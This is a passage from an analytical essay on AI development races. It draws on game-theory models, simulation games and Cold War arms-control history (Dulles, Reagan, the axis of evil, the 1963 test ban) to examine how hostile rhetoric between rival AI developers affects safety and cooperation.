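The scale for capability is arbitrary, so these percentages are not forecasts. The useful result is that, until safety reaches its maximum, halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A well-meaning team that believes its rival would misuse AI has a high *e* and behaves just as dangerously as a spiteful one. Critch's imaginary Alice, who thinks that whatever is good for Bob is equally bad for her, would have an enmity of 2. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

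An accusation of carelessness instead makes the leader's victory look less safe. Suppose the follower's enmity is 0.5 and it wrongly believes the leader's precautions are half as effective as they are. Waiting then looks half as attractive to the follower, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only about 0.27 instead of 0.4. A false reputation for recklessness can therefore force a careful leader to take fewer precautions.

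The follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, so what a trailing company tells its staff about the leader may matter more than what the leader says about the trailing company. The leader's enmity also matters, because a leader that hardly minded losing might keep its safety high and let itself be overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine that case, because they gave every team the same enmity.

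In the model, extra teams also usually increase the danger. At maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster in the last column from 83% to 92%. If distrust of existing leaders helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, it may also have added risk by increasing the number of teams, whatever the new companies thought of their rivals.

The model's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. For two teams at maximum enmity, this ignorance lowers the average chance of disaster from 83% to 75%, because a leader has less reason to cut safety if it doesn't know that a rival is close behind. So telling a hostile rival about one's capabilities could make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, and their model doesn't include incident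 reports or safety methods, which are probably the most useful things for AI companies to share.

These results depend on the assumption that teams can move faster by cutting safety. If careful work took no extra time, a follower would gain nothing by skipping precautions, and its enmity would not endanger anyone. In the model, teams also cannot negotiate or inspect each other, and only the winner's safety affects the outcome.

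### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes one of these assumptions by allowing a disaster to be much worse than a rival's victory. Two countries each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it. The model's "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 to 1, has much the same effect as enmity. It includes hostility between the countries, but also how much the loser benefits from the technology and how fast the winner can turn it into military power.

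The outcome depends mainly on the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe victory. For two evenly matched countries with the maximum winner's advantage and little technological uncertainty, the formulas give three ranges:

- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects a race.
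- Above about 8.9 times, each country will pause whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Less hostile countries would therefore agree to a moratorium at a lower level of danger, and would also stop needing to trust each other at a lower level. Trust decides the outcome only between these boundaries. When one country is far enough ahead, a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Better relations would prevent that only if they also changed what the laggard had to gain.

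Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts, governments and the public have grown more worried about AI since 2023, though they concede that the room for one still looks limited. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. This doesn't affect their algebra, but it is a reason to check their reading of the political trend. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

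Roussel and colleagues assume that each country chooses only once, but companies and governments make new decisions every few months and can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Abraham and colleagues also modelled a repeated game, in which both countries keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat of losing future benefits can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries earn more along the way by cooperating than by racing. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat weakens as AGI seems closer. It also fails if neither country can tell when the other has cheated. Villain framing might therefore do most harm late in a race, when companies can rely less on the threat of retaliation.

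### Races played by people

People in a simulation can lie, bargain and change their minds, which few of these models allow. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as governments and AI developers competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

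Players representing technology companies often stressed safety when talking to governments and neglected it internally. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when a government imposed it. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. The games often ended with players in two national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors.

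In these games, distrust was often justified because players did cheat. A company that trusted everyone would have done badly, so better relations would not have been enough without better checks.

The facilitators also came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement in which rival states guaranteed each other's autonomy and values. They grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a guarantee protected Western countries. In the race model, the guarantee lowers *e* because it makes losing more bearable, so each side has less reason to take risks to win.

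This evidence is suggestive at best. The findings are the recollections of three lead facilitators, who had designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The rules put players in a race from the start, and nobody varied how players described their rivals. The games show that agreements can fail through deception, but not how much villain framing contributes to those failures.

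### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts get worse. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them in a handout for an MIT OpenCourseWare course on American foreign policy. In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to make it behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state decides it was too mild and increases the punishment, and a minor difference can grow into a war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to calm an opponent, who concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the opponent does not believe it and goes too far.

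The two models give opposite advice about accusing a rival AI developer. If the rival races because it is afraid of being overtaken, calling it evil confirms that it has enemies and gives it another reason to hurry. Its competitors would do better to reassure it and limit their criticism to particular acts. If the rival wants to dominate and is testing how much others will tolerate, silence encourages it, and its competitors should state plainly what it is doing and penalize it.

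Villain framing tends to settle this question in advance, because calling a rival evil implies that the deterrence model applies. If that assumption is wrong, the framing can also make the mistake hard to discover. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis used this exchange to show how a state that is sure of its own good intentions takes another's fear as proof of guilt. A company makes the same error when it treats a rival's angry denial as proof of guilt.

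The opposite error, treating an aggressive rival as merely insecure, can be worse. Jervis argued that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but it helped to destroy Europe. Jervis also thought that France's much tougher policy toward Germany may have fed hostility in the 1920s. The right model for a rival can therefore change within a decade, as its leaders and aims change.

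According to the handout, punishment is safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor. One that believes its claims are just will see punishment as unprovoked malice, so a softer approach may be safer. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all presented their companies as the responsible alternative to someone else, which suggests that most of them would see an accusation of evil as malice. But the handout also warns against concessions that strengthen an opponent and so let it take more. A lead in AI may be such an advantage, which is a reason not to give it to a rival but doesn't justify insulting the rival.

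The deterrence model is about punishments and concessions, and an accusation counts as a punishment only if it makes the rival lose something, such as customers or staff. In a later essay, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis points out that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about what counts as harm, because something one side considers a penalty may be a reward to the other. For example, when competitors call a developer reckless, some investors may take it only as a sign that the developer is fast.

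A company often cannot tell whether a rival is frightened or predatory, but it can choose a response that works reasonably well in either case. It can set a definite penalty for a particular act and say what the rival must do to end it. A frightened rival then has a way out, which it would not have if it were treated as a villain, and a predatory one still faces the penalty. Governments have faced the same uncertainty about each other, and some have reduced it with signals of good intent that a predatory state would be unwilling to send.

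## Hostile rhetoric and the fate of arms control talks

In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men and asked for nothing in return. The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, took the cut as a ploy and a sign of economic weakness. He believed the Soviet leaders were wicked and interpreted their concessions accordingly.

The history of arms control can help test whether such beliefs and the hostile language that goes with them ruin negotiations, because historians can often date both the words and the talks. The record is mixed. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a major treaty with it in 1987. After President George W. Bush placed Iran and North Korea in an "axis of evil" in 2002, American cooperation with both broke down, but the phrase was one of several causes and probably not the main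 one.

### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) examines how a statesman's beliefs affect the way he interprets new information, using Dulles as a case study. Holsti argued that decision-makers act on their image of another country, which may not match the country itself. To measure Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, Holsti collected 434 public documents from Dulles's years in office, including speeches, press conferences and congressional testimony. He divided them into 3,584 assertions and scored each on one of four scales, for whether Dulles described Soviet policy as friendly or hostile, the country as strong or weak, its efforts as succeeding or failing, and the Soviet Union in general as good or bad.

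Holsti then compared the average scores from one six-month period to the next. Dulles took friendlier Soviet behaviour as a sign that the country was in trouble rather than that it had improved. When he described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the country as weaker (a correlation of 0.76) and less successful (0.71), but his opinion of whether the country was good or bad was almost unrelated to how hostile he thought its policy was (0.03).

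Holsti called this the "inherent bad faith" model, a term he borrowed from Henry Kissinger. Someone who holds it takes a hostile act as proof of bad character and a friendly act as proof of weakness or trickery. If they think weakness made the rival friendly, they will conclude that the right response to a concession is more pressure. When reporters asked Dulles about the troop cut, he said he would rather have the men doing guard duty than making atomic bombs.

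American archives show that officials talked in much the same way in private. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, found that Dulles thought the Soviets would have cut military spending even without an agreement because it was too heavy a burden. He also suspected them of trying to undermine West Germany's plans to rearm. President Dwight Eisenhower thought they were merely copying his own shift from soldiers to nuclear weapons, and his military advisers argued that a smaller Soviet army would fight better in a nuclear war. In the same period, Dulles described the Kremlin leaders as "generally recognized as evil men".

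Bowen concluded that the Americans had misjudged the cut. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to spend less on soldiers and more on the economy, and he also hoped to reduce tension with the West. He made the cut despite opposition from his military and party elite. The Americans had some grounds for suspicion. Moscow had never published detailed figures for its forces, so nobody in Washington could tell how large the cut was, and the army could quickly recall the men it released. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary.

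Another Soviet cut in January 1958 raised the same doubts. In a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson wrote from Moscow that it probably completed a reduction the Soviets had already announced.

### Why no evidence could refute the belief

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* calls an argument self-sealing when its advocate can reinterpret any challenge to it as support. Dulles argued this way about Soviet disarmament efforts and the friendlier Soviet policy that followed Stalin's death in 1953. He tended to credit good outcomes to American firmness and blame bad ones on things he could not control, so he had little reason to question his own policy.

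Interpreting evidence to fit a belief is sometimes reasonable. Jervis (1968) pointed out in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that nobody can make sense of facts without some theory, and that a few observations that don't fit a well-supported theory shouldn't be enough to overturn it. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but he was not noticeably more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain. Both men interpreted each Nazi action to fit what they already believed.

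The inherent bad faith model differs from ordinary suspicion in that no act by the rival can count against the belief. Suppose an official is 95% sure that a rival government is malign. If he thinks a malign government would cut its army as readily as a benign one, he stays at 95% however many cuts follow. Suppose a second official is equally suspicious but thinks a benign government is three times as likely as a malign one to make such a cut. Bayes' rule lowers his confidence to 86% after one cut, 68% after two and 41% after three, provided that each is separate evidence. An AI company that took a rival's missing safety report as proof of recklessness, and a published one as marketing, would be like the first official, unable to discover that it was wrong.

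Dulles may have been more open to evidence than his speeches suggest. Ullrich (2014), in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56*, agrees that the administration dismissed years of real change in Moscow. In April 1953 Eisenhower asked the Soviets for deeds instead of rhetoric, then failed to recognise the deeds when they came. But Ullrich finds that Eisenhower and Dulles both changed their minds during 1956, after Khrushchev denounced Stalin at a party congress. Dulles kept quiet about it, partly because of that year's presidential election, and American propaganda remained as hostile as before.

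If this is right, Holsti's study is seriously limited, because he measured public statements and a politician may keep calling an enemy wicked after he has begun to doubt it. The episode also suggests that villain framing can limit the choices of the side that uses it. Ullrich cites the historian Melvyn Leffler's argument that the Truman administration used talk of good and evil to win money from Congress for the struggle against communism, and that this talk then constrained later administrations.

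It is harder to say how much Dulles's beliefs damaged the disarmament talks. In May 1955 the Soviets accepted much of a British and French plan for reducing forces, and in September the American delegation placed a reservation on all its earlier proposals. Bowen counts the Soviet offer among the signals that Washington misread. But the two sides also had real disagreements about inspection and the future of Germany. In January 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, produced a new plan that he considered a compromise. According to *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, Dulles and the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that they could find no compromise in it. Stassen thus had to overcome resistance in Washington before he could find out whether the Soviets would accept an agreement.

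American officials did not always misread Moscow. Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War and judged that the Americans misread four, three of them in 1955 and 1956. They correctly assessed another large troop cut in 1960, when Eisenhower was still president but Dulles had died. Bowen doubts that the beliefs of individuals explain such differences. He argues that officials believe an adversary's signal when they can see the adversary's leader risking his own political position to send it.

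### From the "evil empire" to a treaty

At his first press conference as president, in January 1981, Reagan said that the Soviet leaders reserved the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". But RAND (1982) reported that the American political elite had no common view of what the Soviet system was or whether it could change.

Negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) nevertheless opened in Geneva that November. The Soviet Union had deployed new SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe, and NATO planned to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles there from late 1983. Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets scrapped all of theirs, but they refused. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but both governments rejected it. The talks were already in trouble when Reagan made his most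 famous remark about the Soviet Union.

On 8 March 1983 Reagan told a meeting of evangelical Christians in Florida that the Soviet Union was an "evil empire" and "the focus of evil in the modern world". He used this villain framing to urge them to oppose one form of arms control, a freeze on nuclear weapons, which a large protest movement was demanding. The Soviet news agency TASS replied by accusing his administration of "bellicose, lunatic anti-Communism". Yet three weeks before the speech he had talked privately with the Soviet ambassador for nearly two hours, looking for ways to improve relations.

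Relations got much worse that autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks on 23 November, more than eight months after Reagan's speech and one day after West Germany's parliament approved the new American missiles. It gave the missiles as its reason for leaving.

Earlier in November NATO had held Able Archer, an exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert during the exercise. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow was alarmed.

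Historians and officials still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they did not believe war was close. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had reviewed more evidence, found that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles returned to the 1984 view in his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Even if the fear was severe, it is hard to attribute to Reagan's language, because the Soviets also faced missiles that they thought could reach their command posts within minutes.

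A week after the exercise, Reagan himself wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended one. Dulles had been slow to draw such conclusions because they attributed hostile behaviour to fear instead of malice.

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a much softer speech. He spoke of the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war. He also imagined a Russian couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding how much they had in common. Moscow dismissed the speech, and formal talks did not resume that year. But in January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to new negotiations, which opened on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

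Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva that November. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to missile defence. The two men signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres and led to the destruction of 2,692 of them.

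The US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988. Four days later, in Moscow, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. He said he had been talking about "another time, another era". Reagan withdrew the phrase only after both sides had approved the treaty, so the withdrawal cannot have helped to produce it.

### Pressure, tone or Gorbachev

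Some people credit the treaty to American pressure. The final terms were close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981, and the Soviets accepted them only after the American missiles had arrived. Patman, in *Reagan, Gorbachev and the emergence of 'New Political Thinking'*, argues that the first Reagan administration, together with conditions inside the Soviet Union, did much to bring about the new ideas in Soviet foreign policy. But the pressure included missiles and military spending as well as speeches. Gorbachev had something to gain by removing Pershing missiles from Europe, whereas nobody negotiated over the rhetoric. The pressure also brought a delay, because its first visible result was the Soviet walkout.

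In *The Reagan Reversal*, Fischer argues that Reagan began seeking better relations fifteen months before Gorbachev took office. This counts against the idea that Reagan merely responded to a friendlier opponent. Fischer's account also fits the decision to resume talks, which the two governments made while Konstantin Chernenko was still Soviet leader. But Reagan's change of tone did not bring a treaty by itself. Throughout 1984, Soviet leaders treated it much as Dulles had treated earlier Soviet gestures.

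The timing of the concessions points most strongly to Gorbachev. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko all died between November 1982 and March 1985, and none of them had accepted anything like the final terms. Gorbachev also had pressing domestic reasons to make concessions. In *Washington's View of Gorbachev's Perestroika*, Matlock describes a 1986 CIA analysis of the Communist Party's new programme. The agency noted that the programme discussed domestic policy before foreign policy, reversing the order of the 1961 version, and that the party leadership saw a stronger economy as important to its prospects abroad.

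These explanations are compatible. Gorbachev's arrival probably mattered most, but his concessions could have failed with an American president who believed the Soviets inherently acted in bad faith. Such a president would have taken the concessions as proof that the Soviets were weakening and held out for more. Some of Reagan's officials leaned toward this view, but Reagan did not, perhaps partly because he met Gorbachev at four summits in under three years.

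Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare how leaders and their officials judged an adversary's intentions in three cases, including this one. She found strong support for what she calls selective attention, in which different observers rely on different kinds of evidence. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) summarises her view that leaders rely on vivid information, such as a personal meeting, while intelligence analysts concentrate on military strength. But meetings can make things worse. Bowen found that American officials were more suspicious of the Soviets after the 1955 Geneva summit than before it.

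Reagan's harsh words may even have helped the treaty at home. Conservatives compared him to Chamberlain, and one activist called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. These attacks did little damage because Reagan was well known as an enemy of communism. A leader who had always spoken kindly of Moscow would have been more vulnerable to them.

### Iran and the "axis of evil"

Iran and the United States were both enemies of the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, diplomats from the two countries, which had no formal relations, worked together closely. At a conference in Bonn that December, negotiations over a new Afghan government stalled because one faction, the Northern Alliance, wanted too many ministries. James Dobbins, the American envoy, later recalled that the Iranian representative, Javad Zarif, took the faction's delegate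 aside and persuaded him to give way. In January 2002 Iran promised more than $500 million to rebuild Afghanistan.

In his State of the Union address on 29 January 2002, Bush said that Iran, Iraq and North Korea and "their terrorist allies" formed an axis of evil. Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat who had been meeting Iranian officials about Afghanistan, saw his Iranian counterpart in Kabul the next day. Crocker later said that "one word in one speech changed history". He told The New Yorker in 2013 that his counterpart was furious and said the speech had badly damaged him. Qassem Suleimani, the Iranian general behind the cooperation, felt compromised too. The counterpart said Suleimani had been considering a complete rethink of relations with the United States.

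This is about the clearest testimony there is of how a hostile phrase damaged cooperation. The phrase weakened the Iranians who most wanted to cooperate. They had taken a political risk at home by working with Washington, and their opponents could now argue that Iran had gained nothing by it.

But Crocker was recalling the events eleven years later, and the speech was not the only setback. On 3 January, Israel had seized the *Karine A*, a ship carrying about 50 tonnes of weapons that Israeli and American officials believed Iran was sending to the Palestinians. Iran denied it, but the seizure had hardened opinion in Washington before Bush spoke.

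Cooperation also continued after the speech. Dobbins recalled that in March 2002 an Iranian general offered to house and train up to 20,000 recruits for the new Afghan army under American leadership, and that nobody senior in Washington took up the offer. The two countries kept meeting quietly in Geneva until May 2003, when the United States broke off the talks after a bombing in Saudi Arabia that it linked to al-Qaeda members in Iran. So the speech probably reduced Iranian goodwill toward the United States, but the American refusal to use the goodwill that remained may have done more harm.

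### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea and the United States already had an agreement at stake, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. Under it, North Korea froze the reactor and other plants it could use to make plutonium for bombs. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two reactors less suited to that purpose and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The Framework also committed North Korea to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment, the other main route to a bomb.

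The agreement was in trouble well before 2002. Republicans in Congress disliked it, fuel often arrived late, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In March 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell said the new administration would pick up where President Bill Clinton had left off in talks with North Korea. Bush contradicted him the next day, saying he doubted anyone could verify an agreement with such a secretive country. The administration had therefore changed its policy ten months before the speech.

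North Korea called the speech little short of a declaration of war, but contacts picked up again over the following months. Powell met the North Korean foreign minister in July 2002, and in August an American envoy attended a ceremony where builders poured the first concrete for the reactors.

The agreement collapsed over uranium enrichment. That summer American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was acquiring equipment for a large enrichment programme. In October the diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang, and his delegation reported that the officials had admitted to the programme. North Korea later denied making any such admission. In November the consortium stopped the fuel shipments. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

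The phrase "axis of evil" could not have caused North Korea's enrichment programme, because the country had begun buying the technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan by the late 1990s. It cheated even though relations with the United States were improving and the two governments declared in October 2000 that neither had hostile intent towards the other. The Americans may have overestimated the programme's progress, since intelligence officials expressed less confidence in part of their assessment in 2007. But in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

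American opponents of the Framework relied on this evidence. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence was "the hammer" he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. A North Korean government statement of October 2002 did cite the axis of evil, but it also complained about the delayed reactors and American plans for pre-emptive attack. The statement is weak evidence that the rhetoric was a cause, because a government caught breaking an agreement has a strong incentive to blame the other side.

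The phrase may still have made the deal harder to repair. The two governments might have kept the plutonium freeze, the more valuable part of the deal, while they bargained over enrichment. But Bush's officials, who had disliked the deal even before the president called the regime evil, had little wish to reward it afterward.

### Comparing the cases

Dulles used no single phrase that one can date against a breakdown. The other three cases allow a closer comparison:

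| | Did the phrase come before the breakdown? | Did negotiators blame it? | Did domestic opponents use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1983** | Yes, by eight months, but the talks were already deadlocked | No, the Soviets blamed the new missiles | American critics attacked Soviet trustworthiness, but only five senators voted against the treaty |
| **Iran, 2002** | Yes, but so did the seizure of the *Karine A* | Yes, on both sides, by Crocker's account | Iranian hardliners could use it against those who favoured cooperation |
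| **North Korea, 2002** | Yes, but so did the enrichment programme and the change in American policy | The North Korean government did, among other complaints | American critics mainly used the uranium evidence |

Only the INF Treaty went to a vote in the Senate, so the comparison provides little evidence about ratification. The Agreed Framework was not a treaty, and its opponents fought it through the budget. Iran and the United States had no written agreement.

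Three cases are enough to refute the claim that calling a rival evil makes agreement impossible, but not to show how much such language usually matters. People remember these cases because the phrases were famous, while hundreds of insults that made no difference are largely forgotten. The selection could also hide harm, because records of negotiations omit talks that never began for lack of trust. In every case the same government chose both its words and its policy, so nobody can observe what the policy would have done without the words.

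The difference between Geneva and Kabul may be the most useful one for AI developers. The INF talks had official delegations, a definite subject and large stakes for both sides, and they could restart after a walkout. The Iranian channel depended on a few people who trusted each other enough to take a risk. Safety researchers who quietly warn colleagues at a rival company are in much the same position as Crocker's counterpart. If either company's chief executive then calls the other company evil, the researchers may find it hard to justify the next warning to their managers.

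## How governments that distrusted each other reached agreements

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control agreements while each expected the other to cheat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that seeking restraint can itself improve relations, in reply to critics who said that governments could agree only when relations were so good that they no longer needed to. The two governments reached agreements by making small concessions, making others that required real sacrifice, allowing inspections, and having their scientists talk privately. Each method relied on conditions that hold only partly for AI.

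### Small steps that invite a reply

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed what he called an arms race in reverse. In his method, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), one side announces a modest concession as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, carries it out, and invites the rival to respond however it chooses. Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the risk of each step should grow only as the rival reciprocates, the steps should come in different fields and places, and they should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing at first.

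Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, compare GRIT with two other strategies. A government playing tit-for-tat makes one concession and waits for an equivalent before making another. Under conditional reciprocity, it promises to act only if the rival does something specific in return. GRIT requires more patience than either, which makes it better suited to a rival who is convinced the government is acting in bad faith. Dulles could explain away a single Soviet troop cut as a sign of weakness, but a long series of varied concessions would have been harder to dismiss. But a predatory rival can accept several concessions without returning any before the other side gives up.

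### Kennedy's speech and the 1963 test ban

The best-known trial of the idea began on 10 June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy pledged in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not (Kennedy, 1963, *American University Commencement*). He could reverse this concession at any time, and other countries could easily check whether the United States was keeping it.

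Much of the speech was about how Americans saw the Soviet Union. Kennedy called communism repugnant and blamed its expansion for most of the world's tension. But he said that no system was so evil that its people lacked virtue, and that "we are not here distributing blame or pointing the finger of judgment". After listing some wild Soviet claims about American war plans, he quoted a version of Acheson's proverb about the guilty fleeing, then warned Americans against forming an equally distorted picture of the Soviets.

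Khrushchev called Kennedy's June 1963 speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Five days after the speech he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

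The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that gestures of mostly psychological value had lowered tension enough for the governments to negotiate. By autumn the process was stalling. Etzioni thought it had worked too well, because the Soviets had begun to offer initiatives that Washington had to match or lose goodwill. West Germany was also objecting, and an American election was approaching.

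It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, but a member of the public had mailed in at least one copy, and the listing does not show that Kennedy read it. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

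### What else could explain the treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war eight months before Kennedy's speech. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public fear of fallout would probably not have produced a treaty without that shock and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, agree that the crisis made both sides keener on a treaty, and note that the leaders exchanged secret letters before the speech. Kennedy announced in the speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow, so the speech cannot have caused that decision.

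The United States and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating a nuclear test ban that would cover underground tests, but they couldn't agree on inspections. Underground tests can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the Americans first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. They later regarded 8 to 10 as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviets never offered more than 3. Because of this dispute, the treaty they signed in 1963 allowed underground tests and banned only the other kinds, which each country could detect with its own instruments.

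Western governments had proposed this limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused it until the late spring of 1963. Kennedy's speech may explain why he changed his mind, but Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and, according to the American envoy Averell Harriman, wanted to use the treaty to isolate it. GRIT probably helped the governments accept a deal that was already available and easy to check. It did not get them the comprehensive ban that Kennedy had asked for in the same speech.

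The two governments were also careful about accusations after they signed. Gas from their underground tests sometimes drifted across borders, and American officials noted Soviet "technical violations". According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the two countries had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticize each other publicly over such breaches. This may have protected the treaty, but it also kept the public from learning about the breaches.

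### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold ran many laboratory experiments on conciliation. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women played a modified prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. The women first threatened the opponent with a ten-point penalty for failing to cooperate. When they imposed it, the opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from them. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Women who had lost 10 points, the same as the penalty they imposed, cooperated more in the first rounds of promises than those who had lost 5 or 20.

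Conciliation therefore seems to work better after a firm but proportionate response. In 1978 Lindskold and Michael Collins reported that a simulated opponent following GRIT won more cooperation than one playing tit-for-tat, both from individuals and from groups, which are usually more competitive. But these opponents were programmed to keep their promises, and the players risked only points. Bidgood notes the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival who proves trustworthy over small things may still cheat when the stakes rise.

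AI companies can take some first steps that their rivals can see, such as publishing a safety method or delaying a product. Rivals cannot see whether a company has slowed its internal training runs, which is the most important concession in a race. The AI race also has more parties than the test ban negotiations did. Three governments negotiated the ban, and France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. A frontier developer that slows down has several competitors, and a friendly response from one doesn't protect it from the others.

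### Concessions that a cheat would avoid

A concession can fail to reassure a rival because a dishonest government might make it too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out that a concession reassures when it is too dangerous for an untrustworthy party to copy. This is possible only if trustworthy parties are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

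A concession shows that a company is honest only if a cheat would lose too much by making it. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each gets 2 if both race and 4 if both hold back, and a company that races alone gets 5. Suppose a concession would persuade the rival to hold back. An honest company would then hold back too and gain 2, while a cheat would race and gain 3. The cheat would therefore accept a bigger loss to be believed, so a concession that takes the same amount from both proves nothing, however large the loss. If the concession takes 1 from the honest company but 4 from the cheat, because it removes something the cheat needs in order to race, only the honest company will make it.

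In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could resume whenever they liked. The moratorium became more persuasive as it went on, because the Soviet military wanted new weapons and was losing months of work on them. It also brought a concession that Khrushchev would have strongly opposed. In 1986 the Soviets let a private group of American scientists set up seismic instruments near their main test site in Kazakhstan. With the United States still testing, the Soviets resumed their own tests in February 1987.

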